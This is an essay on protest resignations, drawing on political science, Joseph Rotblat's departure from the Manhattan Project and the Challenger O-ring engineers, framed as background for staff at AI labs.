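# Protest resignations by scientists, engineers and officials, and what they suggest for AI labs

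## What a protest resignation is and what it can do

In a protest resignation, someone leaves a post because they object to the institution's conduct, and says so publicly under their own name. Ministers, civil servants, scientists, engineers, auditors and lawyers have resigned in protest over issues including a war, a currency and the design of an aircraft. Most writing on the subject concerns governments. Much of it dates from the years after the Vietnam War and Watergate, when American critics asked why so few officials had resigned and publicly explained why. Protest resignation is now also an issue at AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, because some staff have left over safety and published their reasons.

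### Which departures count

In *Resignation in Protest*, their 1975 survey of American and British officials, Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck give a testable definition of a protest resigner as someone who publicly criticizes the institution, in terms that are "reasonably loud, clear, and, above all, attributable", between six months before leaving and two years after. Shapiro (1976) quotes this definition in *Book Review*, which attacks the book. He had worked for a Republican congressman and thought that Weisband and Franck misunderstood how American government works. His background shaped his objections but does not refute them.

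The test excludes a furious letter that only the boss reads, because it isn't loud, and a farewell note about new challenges, because it isn't clear. An anonymous leak may be both loud and clear, but it doesn't count because nobody has put their name to it. The time window includes someone who leaves in silence and speaks up eighteen months later, but excludes a memoir published three years after leaving. The cutoffs look somewhat arbitrary, as any cutoffs would.

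A quiet resigner leaves over the same sort of objection but does not state it publicly. In a dismissal, the institution makes the decision, although the distinction is less clear when someone threatens to resign over an issue and is promptly fired. Someone who refuses a single task, such as signing one document, may keep the job for years afterwards. Retirement usually has nothing to do with protest. A person who retires early and publicly blames the institution's conduct does fit the definition, but outsiders will find it harder to tell how much that person gave up. Whistleblowing means disclosing suspected wrongdoing to someone able to act on it. Many whistleblowers stay in their jobs, and many protest resigners disclose nothing, because they object to a lawful policy that is already public. *Should We Stay or Should We Go* (Clark, 2022) uses another term, "principled resignation", for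 federal officials who left the first Trump administration. The term leaves open how publicly they objected.

Thomas Jefferson fails Weisband and Franck's test. He resigned as Washington's secretary of state in 1793, at odds with the administration's policies. When Alexander Hamilton defended Washington's neutrality policy in print as Pacificus, Jefferson urged James Madison to answer him, which Madison did as Helvidius. Jefferson would not criticize Washington openly himself, for fear of damaging the young government. He spent two quiet years at Monticello, then returned to lead the opposition party in the election of 1796, and later led it to victory. Weisband and Franck surveyed only the twentieth century, but Shapiro applies their test to Jefferson and thinks the result discredits it. Jefferson does fail the test as defined, because Madison wrote the criticism, under a pseudonym, and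 Jefferson openly returned to politics about when the two-year window closed.

An official who resigns quietly may object strongly in private but does not take the objection to the public. Weisband and Franck cite Dean Acheson, who left the Roosevelt administration in 1933 over its economic policy, as the model of a "ritualistic" quiet resignation. Roosevelt knew how sharply Acheson disagreed, but Acheson did not tell the public. On Shapiro's account, he would not carry out the policy but did not believe he had the right to cripple it with a sensational public quarrel. He left the elected president to answer for it to Congress and the voters.

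A public resignation isn't necessarily a principled one. Weisband and Franck praised Harold Ickes for leaving Truman's cabinet and argued that he was too old to have been seeking the presidency. Truman said that Ickes "wanted to be President in the worst way" and had a habit of "resigning" from Roosevelt's cabinet whenever he failed to get his way. Shapiro concedes that Truman's account may have been self-serving. The test can't settle the dispute because it doesn't consider motive.

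### Exit, voice and loyalty

Most discussions of resignation now use terms from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), which distinguishes two responses to a firm, organization or state that is getting worse. Exit means leaving, as when a customer stops buying, a member quits or a citizen emigrates. Voice means complaining in order to change things. Loyalty leads members to put off leaving and argue instead.

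Exit can work as a corrective when the organization depends on the people who leave. Hirschman was interested in cases where exit fails to do this, such as the Nigerian railways and American public schools. The parents who care most about a school's quality are the most likely to move their children to a private one, and the public school carries on without the people who would have complained most effectively. In such cases, Hirschman wrote, exit achieved nothing and "fatally weakened" voice. The same reasoning applies to staff. If the employees who best understand a problem, and who can most easily find work elsewhere, leave first, the institution may face less internal resistance than before.

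He also suggested that objections can come late because people who gave up a lot to join something tend to put off admitting any doubts. When they can no longer suppress those doubts, they complain with unusual force.

A protest resignation combines exit with voice. Hirschman called the settlers who left Europe for America immigrants rather than émigrés, because they had no thought of improving the places they left or of fighting them from outside. A protest resigner is closer to the émigré who keeps fighting from abroad, and a quiet resigner is closer to the immigrant, though Jefferson, again, is an awkward fit. *Flight as Fight*, a paper that builds on Hirschman's definition, treats some departures as resistance in themselves. Its examples include dissidents who consider leaving authoritarian countries.

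*Quitting in Protest* (Cameron and de Figueiredo 2020) gives a more complicated answer to the question of who leaves first. In its formal model, a president and a civil servant interact over two periods, with an election in between. Policies are points on a line, with the status quo at zero. The civil servant is either a "zealot", who cares about policy, or a "slacker", who only wants the salary. Both players can put effort into turning an aim into a workable proposal, with effort measured as the probability of success, from 0 to 1. The president then picks a proposal or keeps the status quo, and the civil servant either helps to carry out the choice or quits. By assumption, the policy goes ahead either way. A civil servant who quits has "clean hands" but loses any influence over policy in the second period.

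Slackers have no policy reason to quit. Among the zealots, those furthest from the president often stay too, hoping to write policy under a friendlier successor. Some very moderate zealots stay under a president of their own side who has gone too far, expecting to soften the policy later. The people who leave are mostly moderates between these two groups of zealots, and after several changes of party an agency may be left with committed extremists and people who make little effort. This supports Hirschman's worry about losing motivated people, but it rests on strong simplifications: complicity is all or nothing, and nobody can obstruct a policy from within. Cameron and de Figueiredo also cite empirical studies in which departures after a change of party rose most among senior officials and those whose views differed most from the new president's, which is a little hard to reconcile with the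 prediction that extremists often stay.

### Five things a resignation can do

A resignation can end a person's part in something, deprive the institution of their skills, inform outsiders, back up a threat, or withdraw an endorsement. People who argue about whether resigning "works" often have different effects in mind.

The most certain effect of resigning is that it ends the resigner's own part in the wrong. In February 2025 Hagan Scotten, a federal prosecutor in New York, resigned over the Justice Department's demand that prosecutors move to drop the corruption case against the city's mayor, Eric Adams. He wrote that the department would eventually find a fool or a coward to file the motion, and added, "But it never was going to be me." Dorf on Law's *Justifying the DOJ Resignations on Principled and Consequentialist Grounds* (2025) finds the personal-integrity argument for resigning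 in that last sentence. The argument rests on complicity, which is responsibility for a wrong one contributes to, even if others carry it out. It did not matter to this argument how easily the department could find someone else.

How easily someone can be replaced matters a great deal if they resign to deprive an institution of their skill. In October 1973 Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson resigned, and so did his deputy, William Ruckelshaus. The order then went to the solicitor general, Robert Bork, who also opposed the firing but carried it out. He told a congressional subcommittee that if he had resigned too, he doubted any of the senior appointees would have stayed, and that the Justice Department would have been crippled.

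Weisband and Franck place most weight on how protest resignations inform outsiders. They hold that each one benefits the public by exposing hidden issues and supplying inside knowledge, even if the policy doesn't change and the resigner is wrong. Shapiro doubts the quality of the information, because someone who has just staked a career on an objection wants vindication and will be tempted to tell the story selectively. Few people knew, he says, that Richardson had spent the week before Cox's firing helping the White House press Cox into compromises over the Watergate tapes. Governments often can't answer fully without revealing secrets, so they attack the resigner's character instead. Resigners can also withhold the most important fact. When Anthony Eden resigned as British foreign secretary in 1938, he condemned the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, but didn't mention the incident that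 had precipitated his resignation, Chamberlain's rebuff of a secret diplomatic initiative from Roosevelt.

A threat to resign has force only while the person is still in the post. In the mid-1980s the Reagan administration announced lie-detector tests for officials with access to highly classified information. The secretary of state, George Shultz, told reporters that he would leave the minute the government told him it did not trust him, and the White House soon backed down. Repeated threats presumably lose their force, if Truman was right about Ickes. Critics object even to threats that work. Shapiro feared that cabinet members could use them to force a president to abandon options he needed in a crisis. Feaver (2017) argues in *Resign in Protest?* that military officers can already advise within the chain of command, and that when civilian leaders reject the advice, a public rupture is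 very unlikely to serve the country better. He thinks that advocates of resigning in protest exaggerate the benefits and understate the costs.

Withdrawing an endorsement matters most for people whose names lend an institution credibility, such as outside advisers and well-known scientists. A silent exit accomplishes very little for them. Time's *Resignation in Protest* compared departing American officials, who send the president thank-you notes, to guests too polite to say that the party they are leaving is bad. Anyone who reads such a note will assume that the endorsement still stands. An official who wants only to avoid complicity can leave as discreetly as Acheson did.

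### Judging what a resignation achieved

Protest resignations can be compared on four measures. The first is whether the decision that the person objected to changed. The second is whether new information reached someone able to act on it, such as a regulator, a court or a legislature; publicity for facts already known does not count. The third is whether the rules changed later, which may take years and usually has several causes. The fourth is what the leaver suffered, such as lost income, a damaged career, lost friendships or legal trouble. Besides harming the leaver, these losses make the objection more believable, because someone without a real objection would be unlikely to accept them. Staying can also damage a career. Shapiro suspects that Bork lost a seat on the Supreme Court because he fired Cox.

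Richardson's resignation did not stop Nixon from having Cox fired that night. Within months, though, the country had a new special prosecutor, Nixon had begun to give up tapes, and the House had opened an impeachment inquiry. Shapiro credits Richardson and Ruckelshaus with helping to bring this about. He also credits Bork, who kept the prosecution team running and appointed Leon Jaworski to lead it. Both claims could be true, but the order of events can't show how much the resignations or Bork's actions contributed, or whether there would have been a similar outcry if Richardson had fired Cox himself. Shapiro also suspects that Weisband and Franck admire these resignations largely because they approve of how Watergate ended.

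Eden's case shows that an official who resigns in protest can be right without having influence. Chamberlain continued with appeasement after Eden left. War came in 1939, and later generations remembered Eden as one of the few who had objected.

Remembered cases are a biased sample for the same reason. After something goes wrong, people look back for those who warned of it. Suppose 100 people resign with a warning and five of the warnings come true. If the public remembers four of those five but only five of the other 95, then four of the nine remembered warnings came true, and resigners seem to be right almost half the time when the real figure is one in twenty. These numbers are invented, but the distortion will appear whenever warnings that come true are easier to remember.

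It helps to study resignations in general, because famous cases alone would not show the mix of reasons people resign. *Why Do Korean Elected Mayors Resign?* (2020) covers 178 resignations between 1998 and 2014. Common reasons included moral conflict and an inability to influence decisions, but also violations of legal, professional or moral norms.

Weisband and Franck found that only 8.7 percent of American officials who resigned did so in protest, and they compared how protesters and quiet leavers fared afterwards. Shapiro replied that such figures can't show why a protester never returned to government. The protest may have ruined the person's chances, the administration may have changed, or the person may have become too disillusioned to want another post. Showing that a protest influenced a decision requires testimony or papers from the people who made the decision, or a reversal that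 follows a threat within days and has no other obvious cause, as with Shultz's threat over lie detectors.

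## Leaving so as not to take part: Joseph Rotblat and the atomic bomb

Joseph Rotblat (1908–2005) was a Polish physicist who left Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, in December 1944, about seven months before the first test. He is the usual example of a scientist who quit weapons work on principle. His case is a good test of the claim that resigning ends a person's part in a wrong, because his departure did very little else at the time. He resigned quietly, without warning anyone or bargaining for anything. He first explained his reasons to the public in his essay *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), almost four decades after Weisband and Franck's two-year window had closed.

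### Why he joined and why his reason lapsed

Early in 1939, while still in Warsaw, Rotblat found that uranium nuclei give off neutrons when they split. If those neutrons split enough other nuclei quickly enough, they would cause an explosion. In April he moved to Liverpool to work under James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron. In August he went back for his wife, Tola, but she was too ill to travel. On that visit he asked his old teacher, Ludwik Wertenstein, whether he ought to work on a bomb. Wertenstein could see nothing wrong with the calculations. He said he would not do such work himself, but he left the decision to Rotblat's conscience. Rotblat described the conversation to the historian Martin Sherwin in 1989 (*Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History).

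Germany invaded Poland two days after Rotblat left Warsaw. That November, according to the Department of Energy's *Joseph Rotblat*, he raised the idea of a bomb with Chadwick, who gave him two assistants. In the 1985 essay he recalled overcoming his scruples by convincing himself that the only way to stop Germany from using a bomb was to have one too and threaten to retaliate. He never envisaged that the Allies would use it, "not even against the Germans". This reasoning justified helping to build a bomb only as a deterrent, and only while Germany might get one.

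Scientists on the British team had to be British subjects. Rotblat refused to become one because he planned to go home after the war, and Chadwick persuaded General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, to make an exception. Rotblat reached Los Alamos early in 1944 and lodged with the Chadwicks. In March, Groves came to dinner and remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat says in *Rotblat Account*, the part of the essay that the museum reprints, that he had no illusions about Stalin. But thousands of Russians were dying every day on the Eastern Front, and the remark felt to him like the betrayal of an ally. Conversations with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who foresaw a nuclear arms race between East and West, added to his unease.

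Rotblat stayed for about eight more months. Stan Norris, who has written a book about Groves, asked why in a comment on a blog post by Wellerstein (2012), *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*. A reply quoted a 1998 interview with Rotblat that partly answers him. Rotblat had seen how much effort the Americans were putting into the bomb and thought it very unlikely that Germany would get there first, but he could not rule out a German shortcut. He learned from Groves's remark that his superiors had a purpose he objected to, but he still had his own reason for being there. That reason lapsed late in 1944, when Chadwick told him that, according to intelligence reports, the Germans were not working on a bomb. He asked to leave within days.

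Some details of Rotblat's account changed as he retold it. In 1985 he recalled Groves saying that subduing the Soviets was the "real purpose", but would not vouch for the exact words. In a 1986 interview that the Department of Energy quotes, it was the "whole purpose", and by 1989 it was only one purpose. He told Sherwin firmly that Chadwick's news came in October 1944, while the Department of Energy says November. According to Norris, Groves was convinced only around the start of December, after his investigators in Europe found conclusive proof. Groves's remark is plausible, since he testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy from about two weeks after he took charge.

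### How he left

Rotblat needed the consent of Los Alamos's intelligence chief, Captain Peer de Silva, to leave. When Chadwick passed on the request, De Silva produced a thick dossier. According to the dossier, Rotblat planned to go back to England, fly to Soviet-held Poland, parachute in and hand over the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat admitted that part of it was true, because he had been visiting someone in Santa Fe, with Chadwick's permission but against security rules. But the agents had added invented conversations, and he could show that the dates they gave for them were impossible.

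De Silva conceded that the dossier was worthless but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say he was leaving because he was worried about his wife, which was partly true. He learned the following March that the Nazis had murdered her at the Belzec extermination camp. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve, and on the way a box with all his notes and letters vanished from a train between Washington and New York. Some people suspect that De Silva took it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*.

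Because Rotblat had been ordered to keep silent, his departure could not influence his colleagues. They gave him a farewell party and were officially told that he was leaving for personal reasons.

### Checking his account

In *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, Rotblat's biographer Brown (2025) calls the circumstances of his departure "far more complicated" than the 1985 essay's account, "but no less noble". Wellerstein reports that Brown went further at a 2012 event, saying that Rotblat was pushed out. Groves had reluctantly accepted French scientists into the project's Canadian branch. After the liberation of France, they wanted to visit their old chief, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a known Communist. The resulting row gave Chadwick an interest in clearing non-British scientists from his team, and Rotblat was still a Polish citizen.

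The two accounts may be compatible. Wellerstein's footnote dates the French row to December 1944. If Rotblat asked to leave in October or November, his request came first, and the row gave Chadwick a reason to stop resisting it. But both of those dates seem to depend on what Rotblat remembered decades later. Chadwick, his patron, also wanted him in Liverpool to help revive the physics department and collate data that British scientists were bringing home from the project. So Rotblat had a job to go to, and he may have left shortly before he would have had to go anyway. That does not make his reasons insincere, but he gave up less than the essay might suggest.

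Rotblat wrote in the essay that he had left out "extraneous personal elements", but that this did not make them unimportant. The lost box is harder to explain, because the Churchill Archives Centre in Cambridge holds many of his personal papers from Los Alamos. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) finds papers in his archive inconsistent with some aspects of his account.

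Sources differ on the sense in which Rotblat was the only scientist to leave. GBH's summary of its *Interview with Joseph Rotblat, 1986* calls him the only scientist ever to quit the Manhattan Project, which is wrong. Edward Condon, the associate director of Los Alamos, resigned in 1943 after a few weeks because he could not accept Groves's secrecy rules. Holdren (2005), in *Retrospective*, says Rotblat was the only one to leave the American-British project on moral grounds once a German bomb was out of the question. The Department of Energy says only that no other wartime Los Alamos scientist left for moral reasons.

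The Department of Energy's version may well be true, and nobody seems to have named a counterexample. But the claim is weak because it depends on knowing why everyone else left. Before 1985, a historian reading the official reasons for departures would have concluded that Rotblat left because he was worried about his wife. If anyone else left on similar terms and never wrote an essay about it, the records would probably show only the official reason.

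### Colleagues who stayed and scientists who never joined

The laboratory kept working after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Rotblat wanted to know why colleagues who had joined out of fear of Hitler did not leave when he did. The reason he heard most often was curiosity. They wanted to see whether the calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and put off their objections until peace came. A third group agreed with him that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought these three groups together were the minority with a social conscience, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. He gives no numbers, and these are the impressions of someone who chose to leave.

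Some of those who stayed did object, mainly at the project's Chicago laboratory. James Franck, a German-born Nobel laureate, had joined on the understanding that he could give senior officials his views on using the bomb before anyone used it. In 1933 he had publicly resigned his chair at Göttingen in protest at the Nazi law expelling Jews from the civil service, although he was exempt as a war veteran. This time he stayed and chaired a committee of seven. Its report of June 1945, the Franck Report, argued that the United States could not keep a monopoly for long and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control. It also proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island first. Within days a panel of four senior project scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, advised the government that no technical demonstration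 was likely to end the war.

The physicist Leo Szilard, who had served on Franck's committee, then drafted a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Seventy people, including Szilard, signed the July 17 version. Oppenheimer would not let the petition circulate at Los Alamos. The signed petition went through Groves's office, and Truman almost certainly never saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima on August 6. A poll of 150 Chicago scientists that July suggests that few of them held Rotblat's view. The most popular option, with 69 votes, was a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender, while only three scientists chose to keep the bomb out of the war.

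The scientists who stayed and argued did not change the decision either, but they left a dated record of what they had said before the bombing. After the war many of them organized, and their groups merged into the Federation of American Scientists, which campaigned for international control of nuclear energy. Eugene Rabinowitch, one of the seven, became editor of the new Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which published Rotblat's essay forty years later.

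Other physicists never joined the project. Marnham, in *Shadow of the Bomb*, names Max Born and Lise Meitner among the leading physicists who refused to have anything to do with the bomb. They had no role to resign from, but also no standing inside the project from which to object. The American physicist Isidor Rabi, who disliked the idea of physics culminating in such a weapon, turned down the deputy directorship of Los Alamos but agreed to advise the laboratory. His middle position was perhaps more common than either extreme.

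### The complicity argument

Rotblat wrote that his participation had become "pointless", which is a weaker word than "wrong". But he also found the idea of using science to make weapons abhorrent, with deterring Hitler as the single exception. Together the two views give an argument about complicity:

1. Helping to build an atomic bomb is seriously wrong unless the Allies need one to deter Germany.
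2. By late 1944 they no longer needed one for that.
3. A physicist working at Los Alamos knowingly helps to build the bomb.
4. Anyone who knowingly helps with a serious wrong shares responsibility for it, even if the others would manage without that person.
5. People should avoid such responsibility when they can do so at a bearable cost.

It follows that a physicist at Los Alamos should have stopped, which in practice meant leaving. Rotblat's colleagues who stayed can be read as rejecting different premises. Those who thought the bomb would save American lives rejected the first, because they saw another justification for building it. Those who stayed out of curiosity tried to separate building the bomb from using it, so that helping with the test was not yet helping with the wrong. That distinction is hard to defend after what happened to the Chicago petition, because the scientists had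 lost control of the weapon before the debate they were waiting for. Those who feared for their careers were disputing the fifth premise, or at least what counts as bearable. Rotblat had a post waiting in Liverpool, but many of them had no such offer.

The majority, who left the decision to others, rejected the fourth premise, and so does anyone who asks what difference one physicist makes. Two philosophers offer replies. Jonathan Glover, in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), imagines a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. Next time, troubled by their consciences, each takes a single bean from every villager. No bandit now noticeably harms any one villager, yet the villagers go just as hungry, so an imperceptible share of a harm must still matter morally. Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), goes further and holds people accountable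 for joining in a wrong even when their share makes no difference at all. One of his cases is the bombing of Dresden, where the raid would have been much the same without any one crew.

Glover's bandit example does not fully settle the question for a worker who can be replaced. A bandit who stays at home leaves a hundred beans in the villagers' bowls, but if someone else takes his place, the villagers still lose everything.

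### George and the more zealous rival

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams gives a hard case of replaceability, the problem that someone else will do the work if you refuse. George is a newly qualified chemist in poor health who cannot find a job. His wife has to work to support the family, and their small children suffer for it. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George declines because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the research will continue anyway, and that the job will go to a man without scruples who would push it along faster. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the work.

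Someone who judges acts only by their results will tell George to accept the job. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that he would bring a new weapon forward by one month and his rival by six. If George accepts, the weapon arrives five months later than if he refuses, and he can feed his family. Under the complicity argument he should still refuse, because he himself would have brought the weapon forward by a month.

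Williams thought the verdict that George should accept the job was wrong, and that the reasoning behind it was worse. That reasoning treats George as equally responsible for what he does and for what he fails to stop his rival from doing. George has built his life partly around his opposition to these weapons, yet he would have to drop it whenever someone else's plans meant that doing so would produce better results. Williams did accept that results can matter. In a companion case, a man called Jim can save nineteen of twenty captives by shooting one of them himself, and Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should do it.

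The weapon's future victims might fairly complain that George could have delayed it but put his clear conscience ahead of their safety. Williams later answered that the charge of self-indulgence fits someone whose main concern is his own purity, while George may simply be thinking about the weapons. I find this answer only partly convincing, because the victims have the same complaint whatever George was thinking about.

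There are also practical reasons to doubt the deal. George has only the older chemist's word for the rival's zeal, and the older chemist wants to fill the post. Researchers who join in order to go slowly may end up working faster than they intended because of deadlines, colleagues and interest in the problem. Curiosity was the most common reason Rotblat heard for staying. If George displaces the rival, the rival will presumably take another job, possibly in another weapons laboratory. And if every chemist with scruples refused, such laboratories would have fewer people to choose from and might have to pay more for worse ones. But one refusal would not have that effect, and George has to decide on his own. How often real cases resemble his depends on how institutions replace people.

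Rotblat's decision is easier to defend than George's. Nobody has suggested that a more zealous physicist took his place, so leaving did not make matters worse. It probably didn't slow the project either. Since the results don't favor either choice, whether he should have left depends almost entirely on the fourth premise.

Even granting that premise, leaving ended his part only from that date and could not undo what he had already contributed. According to the Department of Energy, his experiments at Liverpool fed into the 1941 British report that helped persuade the Americans to go ahead. He seems to have known this, and told Sherwin that having started the work in Britain gave him a special responsibility. He also stayed in nuclear physics after 1944. Wellerstein, reporting Brown, says that for some years after the war he taught it to people he knew would work on Britain's own atomic program.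 Premise 3 could apply to some of that teaching too. He moved to medical physics at St Bartholomew's Hospital in London around 1950.

### The bomb project, and Pugwash

By the first of the four measures, the resignation achieved nothing. The project tested a bomb in July 1945, and the United States dropped two in August. Rotblat had been one experimenter in a program that employed over 100,000 people, and there is no sign that his leaving delayed it. He also did not get new information to anyone who could act on it. He was able to continue his career, but the spying accusation kept him out of the United States until 1964, according to a profile by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

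His public influence came later. According to Brown, in 1945, after the bombing of Japan and news of his wife's death, Rotblat decided to campaign against nuclear weapons and to leave academic nuclear physics. In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test fell on a Japanese fishing boat. After meeting a scientist who had analyzed the dust, Rotblat worked out that most of the bomb's energy came from fission, which made it far dirtier than the public had been told. He published this despite official opposition. In 1955 he signed Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein's manifesto against nuclear weapons, and in 1957 he helped organize the first Pugwash conference, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met to discuss disarmament.

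It is hard to say how much Pugwash achieved. British Pugwash's *The launch of Keeper of the Nuclear Conscience* (2012) reports that Paul Rogers, a professor of peace studies, credited the organization at the biography's launch with influencing people around Mikhail Gorbachev, but British Pugwash is hardly a neutral source. Times Higher Education's review, *Keeper of the Nuclear Conscience* (2012), says Pugwash was sometimes poorly led and did not always act wisely, though the reviewer thought it and Rotblat deserved the Nobel Peace Prize they shared in 1995. The prize citation, which Holdren quotes, is for efforts to diminish the part played by nuclear arms in international affairs and does not mention Los Alamos.

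His departure may have helped to make him a campaigner, but it can't have added much to Pugwash's public reputation in its first 28 years, because he had not yet told the story. Scientists also didn't need to have left the bomb project early to do this work. Szilard and Rabinowitch stayed on it until the end of the war, and both attended the first Pugwash conference.

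## Objecting without leaving: the engineers of Challenger and Columbia

Unlike Rotblat, who left a project without arguing against it, the engineers who tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 argued for hours, lost, and went to work the next morning. In Hirschman's terms, they chose voice over exit. All seven astronauts died. In 2003, engineers at NASA, the American space agency, suspected that the shuttle Columbia had a damaged wing. They also stayed in their jobs, and another seven astronauts died. The two cases show what people can achieve by objecting from inside, and what a resignation might have added.

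### The O-rings

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two booster rockets in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint. At ignition the pressure twisted the joint slightly apart, and the rings had to move and close the gap within a fraction of a second. If hot gas got past both rings, it could burn through the rocket. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, Thiokol's engineers found that gas had escaped past an inner ring, a problem they called blow-by. In December 1982 NASA put the joint in its most serious category, for parts with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle, but continued the flights.

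Cold stiffens rubber, and Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, compared a cold O-ring to a brick being shoved into a crack and a warm one to a sponge. He had inspected the boosters from a launch in January 1985, when the O-rings were at about 53°F, and found the worst leak of hot gas past the seals so far. That July he warned Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, in a memo that the problem could lead to "a catastrophe of the highest order", as Michigan Public's *40 years after Challenger* (2026) recounts. Six months later the company had a task force working on the joint but was still flying the old design.

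### The night before the launch

The *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), by a commission led by former secretary of state William Rogers, is the main source for the night of January 27. That afternoon, the temperature forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F. Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager in Utah, gathered the engineers and then telephoned Allan McDonald, who directed the company's booster motor project and was in Florida for the launch. McDonald wanted the engineers, not the program managers, to decide, and he asked them to name a minimum launch temperature and defend it.

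At about 8:45 p.m. Eastern time a conference call linked Utah, the Kennedy Space Center in Florida and the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which supervised the boosters for NASA. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson presented the evidence, and Lund recommended that NASA not launch with the O-rings below 53°F. The engineers chose that figure because it was the coldest they had flown. They said the trend looked bad, but they didn't claim that the seals would fail at 52°F.

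The second-worst blow-by had come from a launch at 75°F, so temperature did not seem to explain everything. Boisjoly replied that he had seen the hardware from both flights, and that the soot from the colder one was much blacker and covered a larger arc. When someone asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. The engineers had concentrated on the flights with damage, and so left out the comparison that would have helped them most. After the accident, investigators looked at every flight and found O-ring damage on all four launches with joints below 65°F, but on only three of the twenty warmer ones.

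Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, said the data did not change NASA's existing reasons for flying. He objected to adopting a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. He later said people had taken this remark out of context. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Joe Kilminster, the Thiokol vice president in charge of boosters, asked for five minutes off the line.

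During the half-hour break, Jerald Mason, Thiokol's senior executive in the room, said they had to make a management decision. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both gave up when they saw they weren't persuading the managers. According to Boisjoly, no engineer spoke in favor of launching. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Lund changed his mind. The managers reasoned that an O-ring could lose three times as much material as in the worst case so far and still seal, and that the second ring would hold if the first did not.

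Lund told the commission that Thiokol normally had to prove to Marshall that its motors were ready to fly. That evening, he said, he and the others had slipped into trying to prove that the motor would fail, and they couldn't. McDonald and Boisjoly had noticed the same shift. Thiokol also had money at stake, since its $800 million NASA contract was up for renewal that year. Mason testified that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him, but the commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position to accommodate a major customer.

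At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out the new recommendation to launch. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke. The NASA managers had not heard the argument in Utah and could assume that the engineers had changed their minds. Brian Russell, one of the Thiokol engineers who had opposed the launch, told Michigan Public that he still regrets not saying there was a dissenting view.

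### McDonald's refusal to sign

Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing. As Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, McDonald assumed that he would have to sign it, and told Mulloy that he wouldn't. Kilminster signed it in Utah and sent it by fax. According to McDonald's own notes, while they waited for the fax he told the NASA managers that he would cancel the launch if he were launch director. He cited the cold O-rings, the ice on the launch pad, and the 30-foot seas that were driving back the ships meant to recover the boosters. He added that he would not want to be the one explaining to a board of inquiry why they had launched. The managers told him that these were not his problems, but that they would pass his concerns on.

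McDonald's refusal to sign sounds bolder in his later accounts. In NPR's *Remembering Allan McDonald* (2021), he recalls weighing his career against seven lives and refusing because the risks were too great. In sworn testimony in February 1986, he gave a narrower reason, that the recommendation should come from the engineers who understood the problem best. He also testified that he had supposed the engineers in Utah might have re-examined their data and found it acceptable. His objection that night was real, and he went on arguing after the call ended, but his refusal to sign did not delay anything. Thiokol needed a signature, and Kilminster, who by Mulloy's account signed all the flight readiness papers anyway, signed within the hour.

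Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, about the recovery ships and the ice, but did not mention the O-rings. McDonald, who came back from the fax machine in the middle of the call, heard nothing about O-rings and presumed that they had covered the subject while he was out. Aldrich and three other senior officials later testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections, and the launch director, Gene Thomas, said that they would not have launched if they had known. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff.

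### What happened to McDonald and Boisjoly

At the commission's first public hearing, on February 6, a Marshall manager said that Thiokol had recommended launching and left out the engineers' objections. Four days later, in a closed session, McDonald stood up at the back of the room and told the commissioners that Thiokol had first recommended against launching below 53°F. By the measures used for resignations, McDonald's disclosure was the most useful thing any of the engineers did, because it gave new information to people who could act on it. Boisjoly writes in the Online Ethics Center's *Post-Disaster Treatment* that Thiokol's lawyers advised its witnesses to answer only yes or no and volunteer nothing. He, Thompson and McDonald ignored the advice.

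In May, McDonald and Boisjoly told the commission that Thiokol had moved them to jobs without direct dealings with NASA. "They just took my people away," McDonald said, in the Los Angeles Times' *Engineers Who Fought Launch Given New Jobs*. A Thiokol executive replied that the company had changed a lot of duties but had not demoted anyone. The paper's editorial, *Punishing the Whistle-Blowers*, found this hard to believe. Thiokol moved them only after they testified, so the company seems to have minded what they told outsiders more than what they had said the night before the launch.

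Edward Markey, a Democratic congressman, then introduced a resolution that threatened to bar Thiokol from future NASA contracts because of how it had treated McDonald and any other engineers who had spoken freely. Thiokol gave way, making McDonald a vice president and putting him in charge of redesigning the joint. The new joints worked when shuttle flights resumed in 1988, and he stayed with the company until 2001. His case is unusual because outsiders with power over Thiokol's income took his side within months. NASA also needed someone to fix the joint, and he knew it well.

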